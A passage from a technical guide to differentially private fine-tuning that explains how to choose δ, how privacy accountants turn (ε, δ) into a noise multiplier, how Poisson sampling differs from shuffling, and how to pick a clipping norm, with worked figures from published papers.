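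Deployed systems usually set δ well below 1/n. SwiftKey's δ of 10⁻⁸ with 6.8 million users gives nδ ≈ 0.07, and the 10⁻¹⁰ that the US Census Bureau used for the 2020 census gives about 0.03 for a population of 331 million. But a small δ can still be large relative to the dataset. VaultGemma's δ is 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, but its dataset has roughly 13 billion text sequences, so nδ is around 1.

All of the conventions that depend on n limit the expected number of exposures across the dataset, but each person bears a risk of δ, which grows as the dataset shrinks. Under 1/(2n), the definition allows a patient in a study of 6,000 people an exposure risk of 8 in 100,000, which is 167 times the risk of someone in a dataset of a million. Small medical datasets are often the most sensitive ones. A trainer can avoid the problem by also capping δ at a fixed value, such as 10⁻⁶.

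### Why Gaussian noise does not publish records

DP-SGD cannot fail the way the hospital's procedure does. The privacy loss of an outcome is the logarithm of the ratio between its probabilities with and without the target record, so a loss of 8 means that the record makes the outcome e⁸ times as likely. In the hospital's procedure, the loss is zero if the target's record is not selected and infinite if it is, because a dataset without the record could never have produced that output.

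The Gaussian mechanism adds normally distributed noise to a result that any one record can change by at most a known amount. Each DP-SGD step applies it to the sum of clipped gradients. *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (Balle and Wang, 2018) uses the fact that the mechanism's privacy loss is also normally distributed. For a record that moves the sum by the full clipping norm, the loss has mean 1/(2σ²) and standard deviation 1/σ, or about 1.4 and 1.7 at σ = 0.60. The next table compares this mechanism with one that publishes each record with probability 10⁻⁵. Both satisfy ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

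| Chance that the privacy loss exceeds | Publishing records | Gaussian noise, σ = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 in 100,000 | 3.6 in 100,000 |
| 12 | 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 10 billion |
| 16 | 1 in 100,000 | less than 1 in 10¹⁸ |

With Gaussian noise, the ε bound fails gradually. If ε is 8, a privacy loss slightly above 8 is possible, but a loss of 12 is very rare. No outcome proves that the record was in the dataset, because the noise can produce any sum from either dataset. This still holds when the step is repeated on random batches. Ponomareva and colleagues call this gradual failure "graceful", in contrast to "catastrophic" failure.

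The first row of the table also shows that the loss exceeds 8 more often than δ would suggest. This is because an outcome whose loss L is above ε counts towards δ only in part, with weight 1 − e^(ε−L). At ε = 8, an outcome with a loss of 8.1 counts for about 10% of its probability, one with a loss of 10 for 86%, and one that reveals the record completely for all of it. The δ of a DP-SGD run is therefore not the probability that someone's record leaks. Damien Desfontaines, on the blog *Ted is writing things*, first described δ as the probability that something goes wrong, then warned in a later post that this is a shortcut and sometimes inaccurate. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), a paper on explaining privacy parameters to policymakers, also lists δ as a parameter people often misinterpret.

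Other steps in a training pipeline can still fail catastrophically. Desfontaines gives the example of a survey of favourite colours that adds noise to each colour's count and publishes only the colours whose noisy count reaches 5. If one person chose ultramarine, then with the noise in the example it appears in the results 0.6% of the time, which reveals that somebody chose it. Here δ is the chance of a disclosure. A trainer who builds a vocabulary from private text by keeping the words with a high enough noisy count runs the same risk with rare names. The deltas of separate steps add up, so the vocabulary step needs a very small δ even if the training step could tolerate a larger one.

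*Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) turns the distinction into a choice that people without technical training can make. It sorts mechanisms by whether an attacker who never makes a false accusation could still identify someone. Mechanisms that allow this are prone to catastrophic disclosure, and a data owner who finds that unacceptable should exclude them. The Gaussian mechanism does not allow it. A data owner who also rejects outcomes with an arbitrarily high privacy loss, however rare, has to exclude the Gaussian mechanism too and use noise that strictly bounds the loss, such as Laplace noise.

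An (ε, δ) pair does not show which behaviour applies. Terada and colleagues note that a single pair with δ above zero allows for an attack that identifies members with a true positive rate of δ and no false positives, even if the actual mechanism rules it out. Anyone who sees only "ε = 8, δ = 10⁻⁵" therefore has to allow for the possibility that the mechanism behaves like the hospital's procedure.

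### The privacy profile of Gaussian noise

For Gaussian noise, one formula gives every (ε, δ) pair that the mechanism satisfies. Suppose the mechanism releases a single noisy sum that always includes the target's record if it is in the data. The record moves the sum by at most C, and the noise has standard deviation σC. After dividing the sum by σC, the attacker has to decide whether the result comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 or one with mean μ = 1/σ, both with variance 1.

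1. At an observed value x, the privacy loss is μx − μ²/2.
2. The loss exceeds ε when x is above ε/μ + μ/2. These values of x form the set of outcomes that violates the ε bound most.
3. With the record in the data, x falls in this set with probability Φ(μ/2 − ε/μ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Without the record, the probability is Φ(−μ/2 − ε/μ).
4. The smallest valid δ is the first probability minus e^ε times the second.

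In terms of the noise multiplier, this gives

δ(ε) = Φ(1/(2σ) − εσ) − e^ε · Φ(−1/(2σ) − εσ)

Balle and Wang proved that a Gaussian mechanism satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if and only if δ is at least this large. Their exact condition replaced an older textbook formula, σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε, whose proof covers only ε up to 1. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Reviewing and Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, found many papers that had used the older formula at values of ε where it adds too little noise. For example, at ε = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the older formula gives σ = 0.48, but the real δ at that σ is 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ by the exact formula.

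The whole curve depends on the single number μ. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) made μ a privacy measure in its own right and showed that it describes the Gaussian mechanism exactly. Conversely, a target (ε, δ) pair determines a unique μ, and therefore the noise, as *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2026) notes.

### What a smaller delta costs

The formula can be used to calculate how δ affects the noise multiplier and ε. The second and third columns of the table give the noise multiplier that one Gaussian release needs, and the last column shows how ε changes with δ when the noise is fixed.

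| δ | σ needed at ε = 3 | σ needed at ε = 8 | ε at a fixed σ of 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 1.39 | 0.60 | 8.0 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.54 | 0.65 | 8.8 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1.94 | 0.79 | 11.0 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.06 | 0.83 | 11.6 |

At ε = 8, making δ ten times smaller takes about 9% more noise, and making it 10,000 times smaller takes about 32% more. Zhao and colleagues proved that, at a fixed ε, the minimum noise needed grows only with the square root of ln(1/δ) as δ shrinks. The exact percentages differ for a DP-SGD run because it has many steps and random batches.

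The effect of a smaller δ looks larger when the noise stays the same and ε changes instead. Cheng, Kim and Park (2026), in *Privacy Accounting for Empirical Denoisers*, studied a way of generating images directly from private pictures with calibrated noise. They computed ε for CIFAR-10 at δ = 10⁻⁵ and again at 1/n² = 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. With nothing else changed, ε rose from 0.36 to 0.71 in one setting, from 2.63 to 5.16 in another and from 7.81 to 12.87 in a third. A trainer who moves to a tiny δ and keeps the same noise will therefore report a much larger ε for the same model, which puts careful trainers at a disadvantage when readers look only at ε.

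With Gaussian noise, requiring a smaller δ at the same ε means adding more noise, which also lowers ε at the original δ. For example, noise with σ = 0.79 gives ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ and ε = 5.7 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Requiring δ = 10⁻⁹ at ε = 8 therefore has the same effect as lowering ε from 8 to 5.7 at the usual δ of 10⁻⁵, and a trainer who would not lower ε that far has little reason to require the smaller δ.

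When a secret is hard to guess, little of δ turns into real risk. For the nine-digit number in the earlier example, ε = 3 and δ = 10⁻⁵ alone allow an attacker a chance of about 10,000 in a billion of guessing it. For a single Gaussian release with σ = 1.39, the full curve limits that chance to about 65 in a billion. Adding noise to shrink δ would mostly protect against an event that the mechanism already rules out.

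A small δ is easier to justify when other people will use the pair without knowing the mechanism. The general conversion from add-or-remove to replace-one doubles ε and, at ε = 8, multiplies δ by nearly 3,000. A δ of 10⁻⁵ becomes 0.03, which is useless for any dataset of more than a few dozen records, while 10⁻¹⁰ becomes 3 × 10⁻⁷. Someone who knows that the noise is Gaussian can avoid most of this increase in δ. Replacing a record moves the sum by at most 2C, so the formula applies with σ = 0.30, giving δ = 4 × 10⁻⁴ at ε = 16.

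For a fine-tuning run, a δ of 1/(100n) is a reasonable compromise. It follows the advice to stay far below 1/n and limits the hospital's procedure to a 1% chance of exposing anyone. With 50,000 records, δ is 2 × 10⁻⁷, which requires a σ of about 0.69 for one release at ε = 8, or 15% more noise than a δ of 10⁻⁵. Lowering δ to 10⁻¹⁰ adds roughly another 20%, and makes sense mainly if the pipeline contains a step that can fail catastrophically or if a regulator will see only the (ε, δ) pair. The trainer should fix δ before looking at the resulting ε. Terada and colleagues warn that someone free to choose δ can pick a value that makes ε look small, and a pair with a larger ε can be more private if its δ is smaller.

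### What n counts

In the rule, n is the number of units the guarantee protects, which are training examples under example-level privacy and users under user-level privacy.

The rule can fail when n counts a different unit from the one the guarantee protects. Suppose 50,000 users contribute 20 messages each, for a million messages in total. A user-level guarantee needs δ below 1/50,000, or 2 × 10⁻⁵, and an example-level guarantee needs δ below 10⁻⁶. If the trainer protects single messages but calculates δ = 1/(2n) from the number of users, δ is 10⁻⁵, and the definition allows a mechanism that reveals ten messages in full on average. Basing δ on the number of messages for a user-level guarantee doesn't weaken privacy but requires some extra noise.

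A user's risk can exceed the example-level δ, even when δ is set correctly. If the hospital's procedure published each message with probability 5 × 10⁻⁷, a user with 20 messages would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of having at least one published. A trainer who wants a formal user-level guarantee from the group rule needs a far smaller δ, such as the 10⁻²⁴ in the earlier case of 20 examples per user. For a single Gaussian release at ε = 2, that δ requires a σ of about 5.0, compared with 2.0 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

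With long text, n also depends on how the training code splits the documents. Splitting them into 128-token sequences instead of 512-token ones makes n about four times as large and lowers the ceiling on δ by the same factor. Each record is also a quarter of the size, so the definition allows less text to leak.

### When n is private

Under the add-or-remove convention, neighbouring datasets have different sizes, so n is private information. An attacker who knows every other record and learns that the dataset has exactly 4,217 records can tell by counting whether the target is included. Reporting δ = 1/(2n) to enough digits reveals n. Ponomareva and colleagues mention that the changing size complicates this convention. Hiding n is unnecessary for public benchmarks, such as the ones Li and colleagues used, but it can matter for the patients of a small clinic.

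The simplest solution is to choose δ without using the exact count. A hospital that has publicly said it treats fewer than 100,000 patients a year can set δ = 10⁻⁷ for one year's records, since 1/(100n) is at least that large for any n up to 100,000. Using an upper bound on n is safe because it makes δ smaller. The bound should come from public knowledge, since rounding the real count can also reveal which side of a threshold it falls on.

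If no good public bound exists, the trainer can release a noisy count. Laplace noise with a scale of 10 makes the count 0.1-differentially private, and the result is off by more than 100 about once in 20,000 releases. Adding 100 to the noisy count and using the total as n gives a safe δ in nearly all cases. Releasing the count adds 0.1 to the overall ε.

The remaining option is to use the zero-out or replace-one convention, which treats n as public. This is legitimate if revealing the number of records is harmless, and the trainer should state that assumption along with the guarantee. The sampling rate q raises the same problem, because it is usually computed by dividing the batch size by n. Under add-or-remove, the trainer can fix q as a public number and let the expected batch size depend on the private count, as long as the update still divides the noisy sum by a fixed public constant.

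## How epsilon and delta become an amount of noise

A trainer who has fixed ε and δ still needs the noise multiplier σ that delivers them. For a whole training run, σ also depends on the sampling rate q and the number of steps T, and no simple formula gives it. A privacy accountant solves the easier problem of computing ε from a known σ, and ε always falls as σ rises, so software can search for the right value:

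1. Fix ε, δ, q and T.
2. Guess a σ and compute the ε it gives.
3. Raise σ if that ε is above the target, lower it if there is room to spare, and repeat until σ barely changes.

### Where the textbook formula breaks down

The older textbook formula σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε applies only up to ε = 1. It also describes a single release that uses every record, but fine-tuning has hundreds of steps on random batches.

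A trainer could apply the formula to a whole run by giving each step an equal share of the budget. In the restaurant example from earlier, with 40,000 records, batches of 1,024, 390 steps, ε = 3 and δ = 1.25 × 10⁻⁵, each step gets an ε of 3/390, or about 0.0077. A record enters a given batch with probability q = 2.56%, and the standard rule for random sampling reduces a step's ε to roughly q(e^ε − 1), so the noise can be set for an ε of 0.26. The formula then gives σ ≈ 20. With an accountant, about σ = 1.2 is enough for the same guarantee.

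The privacy loss of a step, which is the logarithm of the probability ratio introduced earlier, is sometimes positive and sometimes negative, so much of it cancels over a run. Privacy accountants track this cancellation, whereas adding up ε values assumes that every step goes as badly as possible for the same record.

### Rényi accounting

Probability ratios multiply from one step to the next, so privacy losses add. Rényi DP summarises the loss with one number for each order α above 1:

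D_α = 1/(α − 1) · ln E[(P/Q)^α]

Here P and Q are the probabilities of an outcome with and without the target record, and E averages over the outcomes without it. High orders give more weight to rare outcomes that reveal a lot. The accountant then works as follows:

1. For each order on a list, compute D_α for one step. When α is a whole number, this is 1/(α − 1) times the logarithm of Σ (α choose k) · (1 − q)^(α−k) · q^k · e^(k(k−1)/(2σ²)), summed over k from 0 to α.
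2. Multiply by T, because the values for successive steps add.
3. Convert the total to ε by adding ln(1/δ)/(α − 1).
4. Report the smallest ε that any order gives.

For the restaurant example at σ = 1.2, four of the orders give:

| Order α | Total over 390 steps | Conversion term | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.55 | 3.76 | 4.31 |
| 6 | 0.89 | 2.26 | 3.15 |
| 8 | 1.34 | 1.61 | 2.95 |
| 10 | 2.39 | 1.25 | 3.65 |

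All four values are valid, so the accountant reports the smallest, 2.95. At σ = 1.0 the best order gives about 4.2, so a search for the noise level that gives ε = 3 stops just below σ = 1.2. The third step uses the original conversion, which is loose. A tighter formula, now common in DP software, lowers 2.95 to about 2.5 with the same noise.

### Numerical composition

Even the best conversion loses information, because it summarizes the whole distribution of the privacy loss with a single average. Newer accountants compute the distribution itself. After dividing by the clipping norm, the worst case for one step is telling the normal distribution N(0, σ²) from a mixture that draws from N(0, σ²) with probability 1 − q and from N(1, σ²) with probability q. The accountant computes the distribution of the privacy loss in that case on a fine grid, then combines T copies of it with a fast Fourier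 transform to get the distribution of the total loss. From this it computes δ for any ε, weighting the losses above ε in the same way as for a single release. The software can also bound the rounding error, which gives the trainer upper and lower limits on ε.

Ponomareva and colleagues compared the two methods on a dataset of a million examples with batches of 5,000, σ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶. Li and colleagues chose their noise with a Rényi accountant and then recomputed ε numerically.

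| Run | ε, Rényi | ε, numerical |
|---|---|---|
| A million examples, 1 pass | 1.2 | 0.59 |
| A million examples, 100 passes | 4.95 | 4.62 |
| GPT-2 on restaurant data | 3 | 2.67 |
| GPT-2 on restaurant data | 8 | 6.98 |
| RoBERTa on film reviews, 3 passes | 3 | 2.41 |

(The main text of Li and colleagues gives slightly higher numerical values for the restaurant data, 2.75 and 7.27, in a table that lists one value for several fine-tuning methods.)

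The gap is widest for short runs. Rényi accounting never understates ε, so a model calibrated with it is slightly more private than its stated ε and trained with slightly more noise than necessary. Near σ = 1.2 in the restaurant example, ε falls by about 2% for every 1% of extra noise, so the 11% difference between 3 and 2.67 corresponds to only 5 or 6% of the noise. Removing that noise still improves accuracy while meeting the target ε, so there is little reason to use a Rényi accountant for a new DP-SGD run. Comparisons with older papers need some care, since an ε reported as 3 in 2021 may be 2.7 by current methods.

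### How epsilon depends on q, T and σ

Accountants give numbers without much insight into what drives them. A rough formula for μ, the number that fixes a Gaussian release's whole privacy profile, helps here. After many steps the run behaves almost like a single Gaussian release with

μ ≈ q · √(T · (e^(1/σ²) − 1))

When σ is above about 2, μ is close to q√T/σ. Doubling the sampling rate then doubles μ, while doubling the number of steps raises it by only 41%. When σ is below 1, the exponential makes μ rise much faster as σ falls. Reducing σ from 1 to 0.5 multiplies μ by 5.6, which is why accountants rarely return very small noise multipliers.

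The formula understates ε, so it is unsafe for reporting. On the restaurant runs, Li and colleagues got ε values of 2.33 and 5.51 from the formula, while the numerical values were 2.67 and 6.98.

### Batch size with a fixed number of steps

A larger batch raises q, so each step needs a larger σ. But averaging the gradient divides the noise by the batch size B, which leaves a standard deviation of σC/B per coordinate. Li and colleagues therefore compare batch sizes by the effective noise multiplier, σ/q = σn/B.

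The table applies the rough formula to 50,000 records and 500 steps, with a target of ε = 3 and δ = 10⁻⁵.

| Batch size | Passes over the data | σ | σn/B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 0.64 | 64 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.88 | 44 |
| 4,000 | 40 | 2.6 | 32 |
| 16,000 | 160 | 10 | 31 |
| 50,000 | 500 | 31 | 31 |

At first σ grows much more slowly than the batch, so the effective noise drops. Once σ is well above 1, it grows in proportion to the batch, and the effective noise levels off. Going from 1,000 to 4,000 examples removes about a quarter of the noise for four times the computation, and going to 16,000 removes another 3%. A full accountant would give somewhat more noise in the top rows, so the early gains are larger than shown. Li and colleagues found the same pattern in training. With the number of steps fixed, larger batches almost always gave better models, and the signal-to-noise ratio in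 the first 30 updates predicted the final score well, up to a threshold.

Ponomareva and colleagues recommend the common practice of plotting the noise in the averaged gradient against batch size and choosing the smallest batch on the flat part of the curve.

### Batch size with a fixed number of epochs

Most people who train models have limited computing time, which fixes the number of epochs E (passes over the data) rather than the number of steps. Doubling the batch size then halves the number of steps. *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning* (Rehn, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) shows that the usual recipe fails in this setting. The noise in the averaged gradient keeps falling as the batch grows to the full dataset, so following the recipe always leads to using the full dataset as one batch, but very large batches performed worse.

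One proposal is to look at the cumulative noise σ√T. Training on n examples for E epochs sums about nE clipped gradients, regardless of batch size, while T independent steps add noise with a total standard deviation of σC√T per coordinate. With n and E fixed, σ√T therefore determines how large the noise is relative to the summed gradients, at least as long as the gradients do not change much during training.

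When σ is large, the rough formula reduces to μ ≈ q√T/σ. Since qT = E, the cumulative noise σ√T is then about E/μ whatever the batch size. For 50,000 records, 8 epochs and ε = 1, σ√T is about 33 with batches of 1,024 and about 30 with batches of 16,384. The larger batch lowers the noise by 9% but cuts the run from 390 steps to 24. At ε = 8 the same change roughly halves the noise, so the larger batch helps more.

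Too few steps can reduce accuracy, separately from the effect of noise. When Rehn and colleagues fine-tuned a small vision model on CIFAR-100, they needed at least about 20 steps for good accuracy, whatever the number of epochs. The minimum differed on another image dataset. They recommend using the smallest batch whose cumulative noise is close to the lowest available, and checking that the run has enough steps. Tight privacy therefore favours moderate batches, and training for more epochs makes larger ones practical.

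The evidence is fairly strong for this kind of fine-tuning, because Rehn and colleagues searched over learning rate, batch size and clipping norm together, with batches from 256 up to the whole dataset. They also found that the best clipping norm depends on how hard the task is. However, most of their experiments trained only a small part of an image model. Li and colleagues trained all of GPT-2 on the restaurant data for a fixed number of epochs at ε = 3, and got their best scores from large batches combined with large learning rates. For their main results they searched over batches of 512 and 1,024, which left hundreds of steps, so the two findings are compatible.

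A trainer can plot σ√T before any training, because the accountant computes σ from only q, T, ε and δ. Finding the minimum number of steps requires training runs, preferably on public data. Li and colleagues advise keeping the sampling rate, not the batch size, when reusing settings on a dataset of a different size, because a batch of 1,024 that works for 40,000 records can be far too noisy for a million.

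### A published calculation

All these calculations assume that each record enters each batch independently with probability q, which is called Poisson sampling. An output of the TensorFlow Privacy library, which Chua, Ghazi and colleagues reproduce in their slides for *How Private are DP-SGD implementations?*, shows how much depends on this assumption. The run has 10,000 examples, batches of 64, a noise multiplier of 2.0, 5 epochs and δ = 10⁻⁶. The library prints two values:

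- ε = 12.595 if each example occurs once per epoch, in any order.
- ε = 1.199 if the batches come from Poisson sampling.

The exact Gaussian formula reproduces the first value. The run uses microbatching, in which the code clips the average gradient of a small group of examples. One example can reverse a clipped average of length C, changing it by 2C, so a noise multiplier of 2.0 protects only as well as 1.0 would when clipping each example separately. Each example is used five times, and five Gaussian releases are equivalent to one with the noise divided by √5, which gives σ = 1.0/√5 = 0.447. At this σ and ε = 12.595, the formula gives δ = 10⁻⁶.

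The second value comes from numerical composition with q = 0.0064 and about 781 steps. It is ten times smaller because an attacker doesn't know which steps, if any, used the record. To guarantee ε = 1.199 with no assumption about sampling, the same run would need a noise multiplier of about 16 instead of 2.

### Most code shuffles

Training code rarely uses Poisson sampling. It usually shuffles the dataset and splits it into batches of equal size, so every record appears exactly once per epoch. Shuffled batches are faster to load, and their constant size suits compilers and chips that need fixed input shapes. The original DP-SGD paper of 2016 described shuffling in practice but analysed Poisson sampling for convenience. TensorFlow's developers have deprecated *tf_privacy.compute_dp_sgd_privacy*, which returns only the Poisson figure, partly because they consider Poisson sampling rare in practice.

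For years researchers treated the difference as harmless. Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in the paper *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, showed that it can be very large. For a single epoch of 10,000 steps at δ = 10⁻⁶, they found:

| Noise multiplier | ε, Poisson sampling | ε, shuffling | ε, fixed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | below 1.96 | above 10.994 | about 10.997 |
| 1.3 | below 0.031 | above 0.26 | about 3.6 |

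The 3.6 follows from the exact Gaussian formula. At σ = 0.5, shuffling gives almost no more protection than a fixed order that everyone knows. At σ = 1.3 it might give much more, but nobody has proved how much, and the true value could lie anywhere between the last two columns.

The extra leakage comes from the fixed batch size. In their worst case, the target's gradient is +1 and every other record's is −1. Shuffling gives every batch the same size b, so each batch without the target sums to exactly −b before noise. The target's batch sums to −b + 2, or to −b + 1 if a blank record has replaced the target. An attacker can subtract the known −b from every sum and look for the largest remaining value, which stands out when the noise is small. Poisson sampling undermines this attack because the number of other records in each batch is random and independent of the target.

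Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable DP-SGD*, extended the result to several epochs, including the case where the code reshuffles before each one. They also measured the effect on accuracy by training models to predict ad clicks on about 46 million records, at ε = 5 and with batch sizes from 1,024 to 262,144. With equal noise, shuffling and Poisson sampling gave about equally good models. With the extra noise that their lower bound requires for shuffling, shuffling did worse than Poisson sampling, and a complete analysis could only increase that noise. The order reverses at high ε, where Poisson sampling needs slightly more noise, probably because it can draw the same record several times in an epoch.

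Shuffling remains common despite these results. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) describes leading implementations that shuffle while reporting Poisson guarantees, and *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) still finds that many large-scale implementations prefer shuffling for speed. According to *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026), worst-case limits on the trade-off between privacy and accuracy apply to both shuffling and Poisson sampling, up to constant factors, so better sampling will not make DP-SGD's accuracy loss small.

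In the restaurant example, with σ = 1.2 and ten epochs, Poisson sampling gives an ε below 3. If the code shuffles instead, the trainer can safely claim only an ε of about 14, the value for a fixed order.

### What to do about it

The simplest remedy is Poisson sampling, which the Opacus library offers. It works well when the computer can fetch any record quickly, for instance because the whole dataset fits in memory. Most private fine-tuning sets are small enough for that, so a trainer who uses Opacus has little reason to shuffle instead.

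For larger datasets or hardware that needs fixed shapes, Chua and colleagues developed truncated Poisson sampling. The code draws a Poisson batch, drops random examples if there are more than a fixed cap, and fills any empty places with dummy examples of zero weight. Truncation adds at most

T · (1 + e^ε) · Pr[batch size exceeds the cap]

to δ. In the restaurant example a cap of 1,300, about a quarter above the expected batch size of 1,024, makes this term negligible. The cost is some wasted computation on dummies. Random sampling also misses some records altogether, about 37% in a single epoch but under 1% in five. That lowered accuracy in ordinary training, but made no visible difference once the noise was in place.

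A later sampler places each record independently in one random batch per epoch. Every record is still used once per epoch, as with shuffling, but the positions of the other records no longer reveal which batch contains the target.

Teams that cannot change their data pipeline can use DP-FTRL, which does not need random sampling. It adds noise correlated across steps, so that later noise cancels part of the earlier noise, and its guarantee requires only a limit on how often each record appears. Google has used it for production models trained on phones, where random sampling is hard to arrange.

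If a model was trained with shuffled batches, the trainer can compute the fixed-order value, using the exact Gaussian formula with σ divided by √E, and report it beside the Poisson value. Code that shuffles only within a small buffer, as many data loaders do for large files, needs the same treatment because the known results for shuffling assume that the whole dataset is shuffled.

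## Choosing a fixed clipping norm

The clipping norm C does not affect ε or δ, so the best value balances the distortion from a low C, called bias, against the extra noise from a high one. Published values differ by a factor of several hundred. Papers on language models often use 0.1, while Rehn and colleagues got their best results for some vision models at values above 40.

### Error as bias plus noise

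Rehn and colleagues measure how far the noisy sum of clipped gradients lies from the true sum. For one batch, the expected squared distance is

error(C) = σ²C²d + ‖Σ (1 − C/‖gᵢ‖) · gᵢ‖²

where d is the number of trained parameters and the sum covers only the gradients longer than C. The first term is the noise variance, σ²C² in each of d coordinates. The second is the squared length of everything that clipping removes. The two simply add because the noise has mean zero and does not depend on the gradients.

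Raising C increases the first term and usually shrinks the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives the value that minimizes the error:

C* = (N · G) / (N · N + σ²d)

G is the sum of the gradients longer than C*, and N is the sum of the same gradients after scaling each to length 1. C* appears on both sides because it determines which gradients are in these sums. The minimum can also fall at the length of one of the gradients, where the error curve has a kink.

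A simple case shows how the expression behaves. Suppose a batch has k gradients, all of length L and all pointing the same way. Then N · G is k²L and N · N is k², so

C* = L · k² / (k² + σ²d)

| Trained parameters (d) | σ | C* for a batch of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1 | 0.95 L |
| 50,000 | 5 | 0.44 L |
| 5 million | 1 | 0.17 L |

For the same gradients, more noise lowers C*, which matches the usual theoretical advice to use a smaller clipping norm for tighter privacy. But C* also grows in proportion to the gradient length L. If raising σ from 1 to 5 makes the model learn so much less that its gradients stay more than twice as long as they would at σ = 1, C* increases.

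Rehn and colleagues connect this error to training progress. For a smooth loss and a small enough learning rate η, they prove that

expected loss after a step ≤ current loss − (η/2) · ‖true gradient‖² + (η/2) · error(C)

A smaller error therefore means the bound guarantees more progress. They use C* only to explain their results, because computing it would require looking at the private gradients.

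Some earlier theoretical work avoided the bias by setting C to the largest length any example's gradient could have. *Beyond Uniform Lipschitz Condition in Differentially Private Optimization* (2022) argues against that choice because the noise from a large C can slow convergence more than the bias from a small one.

Squared error is an imperfect guide to accuracy because it counts the shrinking of the gradient sum as error, even when a higher learning rate would make up for it. In the simple case above, every C up to L gives a sum with the same direction and signal-to-noise ratio, so adjusting the learning rate for each C would produce the same results.

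### The clipping norm and the learning rate

If every gradient in the batch is longer than C, clipping replaces each gradient g with C · g/‖g‖. The DP-SGD update becomes

θ_new = θ − (ηC/B) · [Σ gᵢ/‖gᵢ‖ + σZ]

The clipping norm and the learning rate now appear only as the product ηC. Halving C and doubling η gives exactly the same step.

Experiments on image classification show the same relation. Ponomareva and colleagues reproduce a grid from *Toward Training at ImageNet Scale with Differential Privacy* (Kurakin, Song and colleagues, 2022) that gives the accuracy for each pair of clipping norm and learning rate. The best results lie on a diagonal where the product of the clipping norm C and the learning rate is constant. The diagonal ends where C exceeds the gradients' lengths, because a higher C then adds noise but no signal, and accuracy quickly drops to zero. Without noise, C can be raised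 without limit, and the best learning rate stops changing once C exceeds the gradients' lengths.

Comparing values of C at a single learning rate can be misleading. In DP-SGD, raising C from 0.1 to 1 also makes every step ten times longer, so a worse result may only mean that the learning rate is now too high. *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (2022) divides the noisy sum by C so that only the learning rate sets the step length. With this change, the best learning rate for the image classifier WideResNet-16-4 was the same for every C up to 1, and accuracy depended less on C. The paper therefore fixed C at 1 for all its experiments.

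The two forms are equivalent if the learning rate in the divided form is C times the learning rate in the standard form, so anyone copying a published DP-SGD setting needs to know which form the code uses. For example, a learning rate of 2 at C = 0.1 in the standard form is equivalent to a learning rate of 0.2 in the divided form.

Adam removes most of the dependence. It divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. When clipping shortens every gradient, changing C multiplies both by the same factor, which cancels in the division. *Differentially Private Generation of Small Images* (2020) gives this derivation and reports that an image generator got its best quality scores with a C this small. *Automatic Clipping* (2022) removes the need to choose C.

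The cancellation is not quite complete because Adam adds a small constant to its denominator, usually 10⁻⁸, which does not scale with C. In the earlier restaurant example, with σ = 1.2 and batches of 1,024, the noise in the averaged gradient is about 10⁻⁴ per coordinate at C = 0.1, so the constant makes no difference. At C = 10⁻⁵, the noise would be about 10⁻⁸, and the constant would shorten the steps noticeably. Weight decay also breaks the cancellation if the code adds it to the gradient before Adam's scaling. Dividing the noisy sum by C avoids both problems.

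With a well-tuned learning rate, the clipping norm C affects training mainly when it is high enough to leave some gradients unclipped. In that range, C changes the weight of long gradients relative to short ones and the size of the noise relative to the signal.

### How small norms became the default

The best-known evidence for a small C in language models comes from Li and colleagues. Using DP-Adam at ε = 3, they got the best models when C was small enough to clip almost every gradient throughout training. They explained that a C much larger than the gradient norms adds more noise than necessary. Their default was C = 0.1 for both GPT-2 on the restaurant data and RoBERTa on film reviews.

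They then kept C = 0.1 for full fine-tuning and for four of the five methods that train fewer parameters. For the fifth, they also tried 1 and 10. They chose the settings on the restaurant data and reused them for the other tasks. Much of the apparent support for 0.1 therefore comes from a single dataset of short, similar texts.

Li and colleagues varied C while keeping the other settings at their defaults, including a learning rate of 0.001, so a larger C might have done better with a different learning rate. Their result also supports a range of small values rather than 0.1 specifically, because Adam cancels the scale of C when clipping affects every gradient, and any other value below the gradient lengths should have worked about as well.

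Dadsetan and Rudzicz also found little difference between small values. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on film reviews at ε = 6.7 with LoRA, a method that freezes the pretrained model and trains small matrices added to it. After 150 steps, accuracy was:

| Clipping norm | Accuracy after 150 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89.9% |
| 1 | 89.5% |
| 10 | 50.9% |

An accuracy of 50.9% on this two-way task means the model had learned nothing yet. But the comparison covers only the start of training. In the main experiments, which used C = 10, the same model reached 87.9% after 200 steps and 91.8% after 400. The larger norm delayed learning, and the early gap is weak evidence about the final model.

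*Private Fine-tuning of Large Language Models with Zeroth-order Optimization* (Tang, Panda and colleagues, 2024) describes a training method that does not compute gradients. The method shifts the model's parameters in a random direction and in the opposite direction, compares each example's loss at the two points, and clips the difference. At ε = 0.35, the score on a question-answering task was 66.0 at C = 1, 74.3 at 0.1, 76.8 at 0.05 and 75.4 at 0.01. These values of C do not carry over to DP-SGD, because here C limits a single number, the difference between two losses. As with DP-SGD, though, a wide range of small values works about equally well, and the score falls sharply above that range.

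Many researchers then fixed C at 0.1 or 1 for all their experiments and tuned only the learning rate, which saves a lot of computation. This is safe as long as the best C lies in the flat range, but the early experiments did not test whether it does on harder tasks or at much tighter privacy.

### ClipSearch

Ponomareva and colleagues recommend looking for C in each new setting with a procedure they call ClipSearch. It assumes that the trainer already has good settings for ordinary training:

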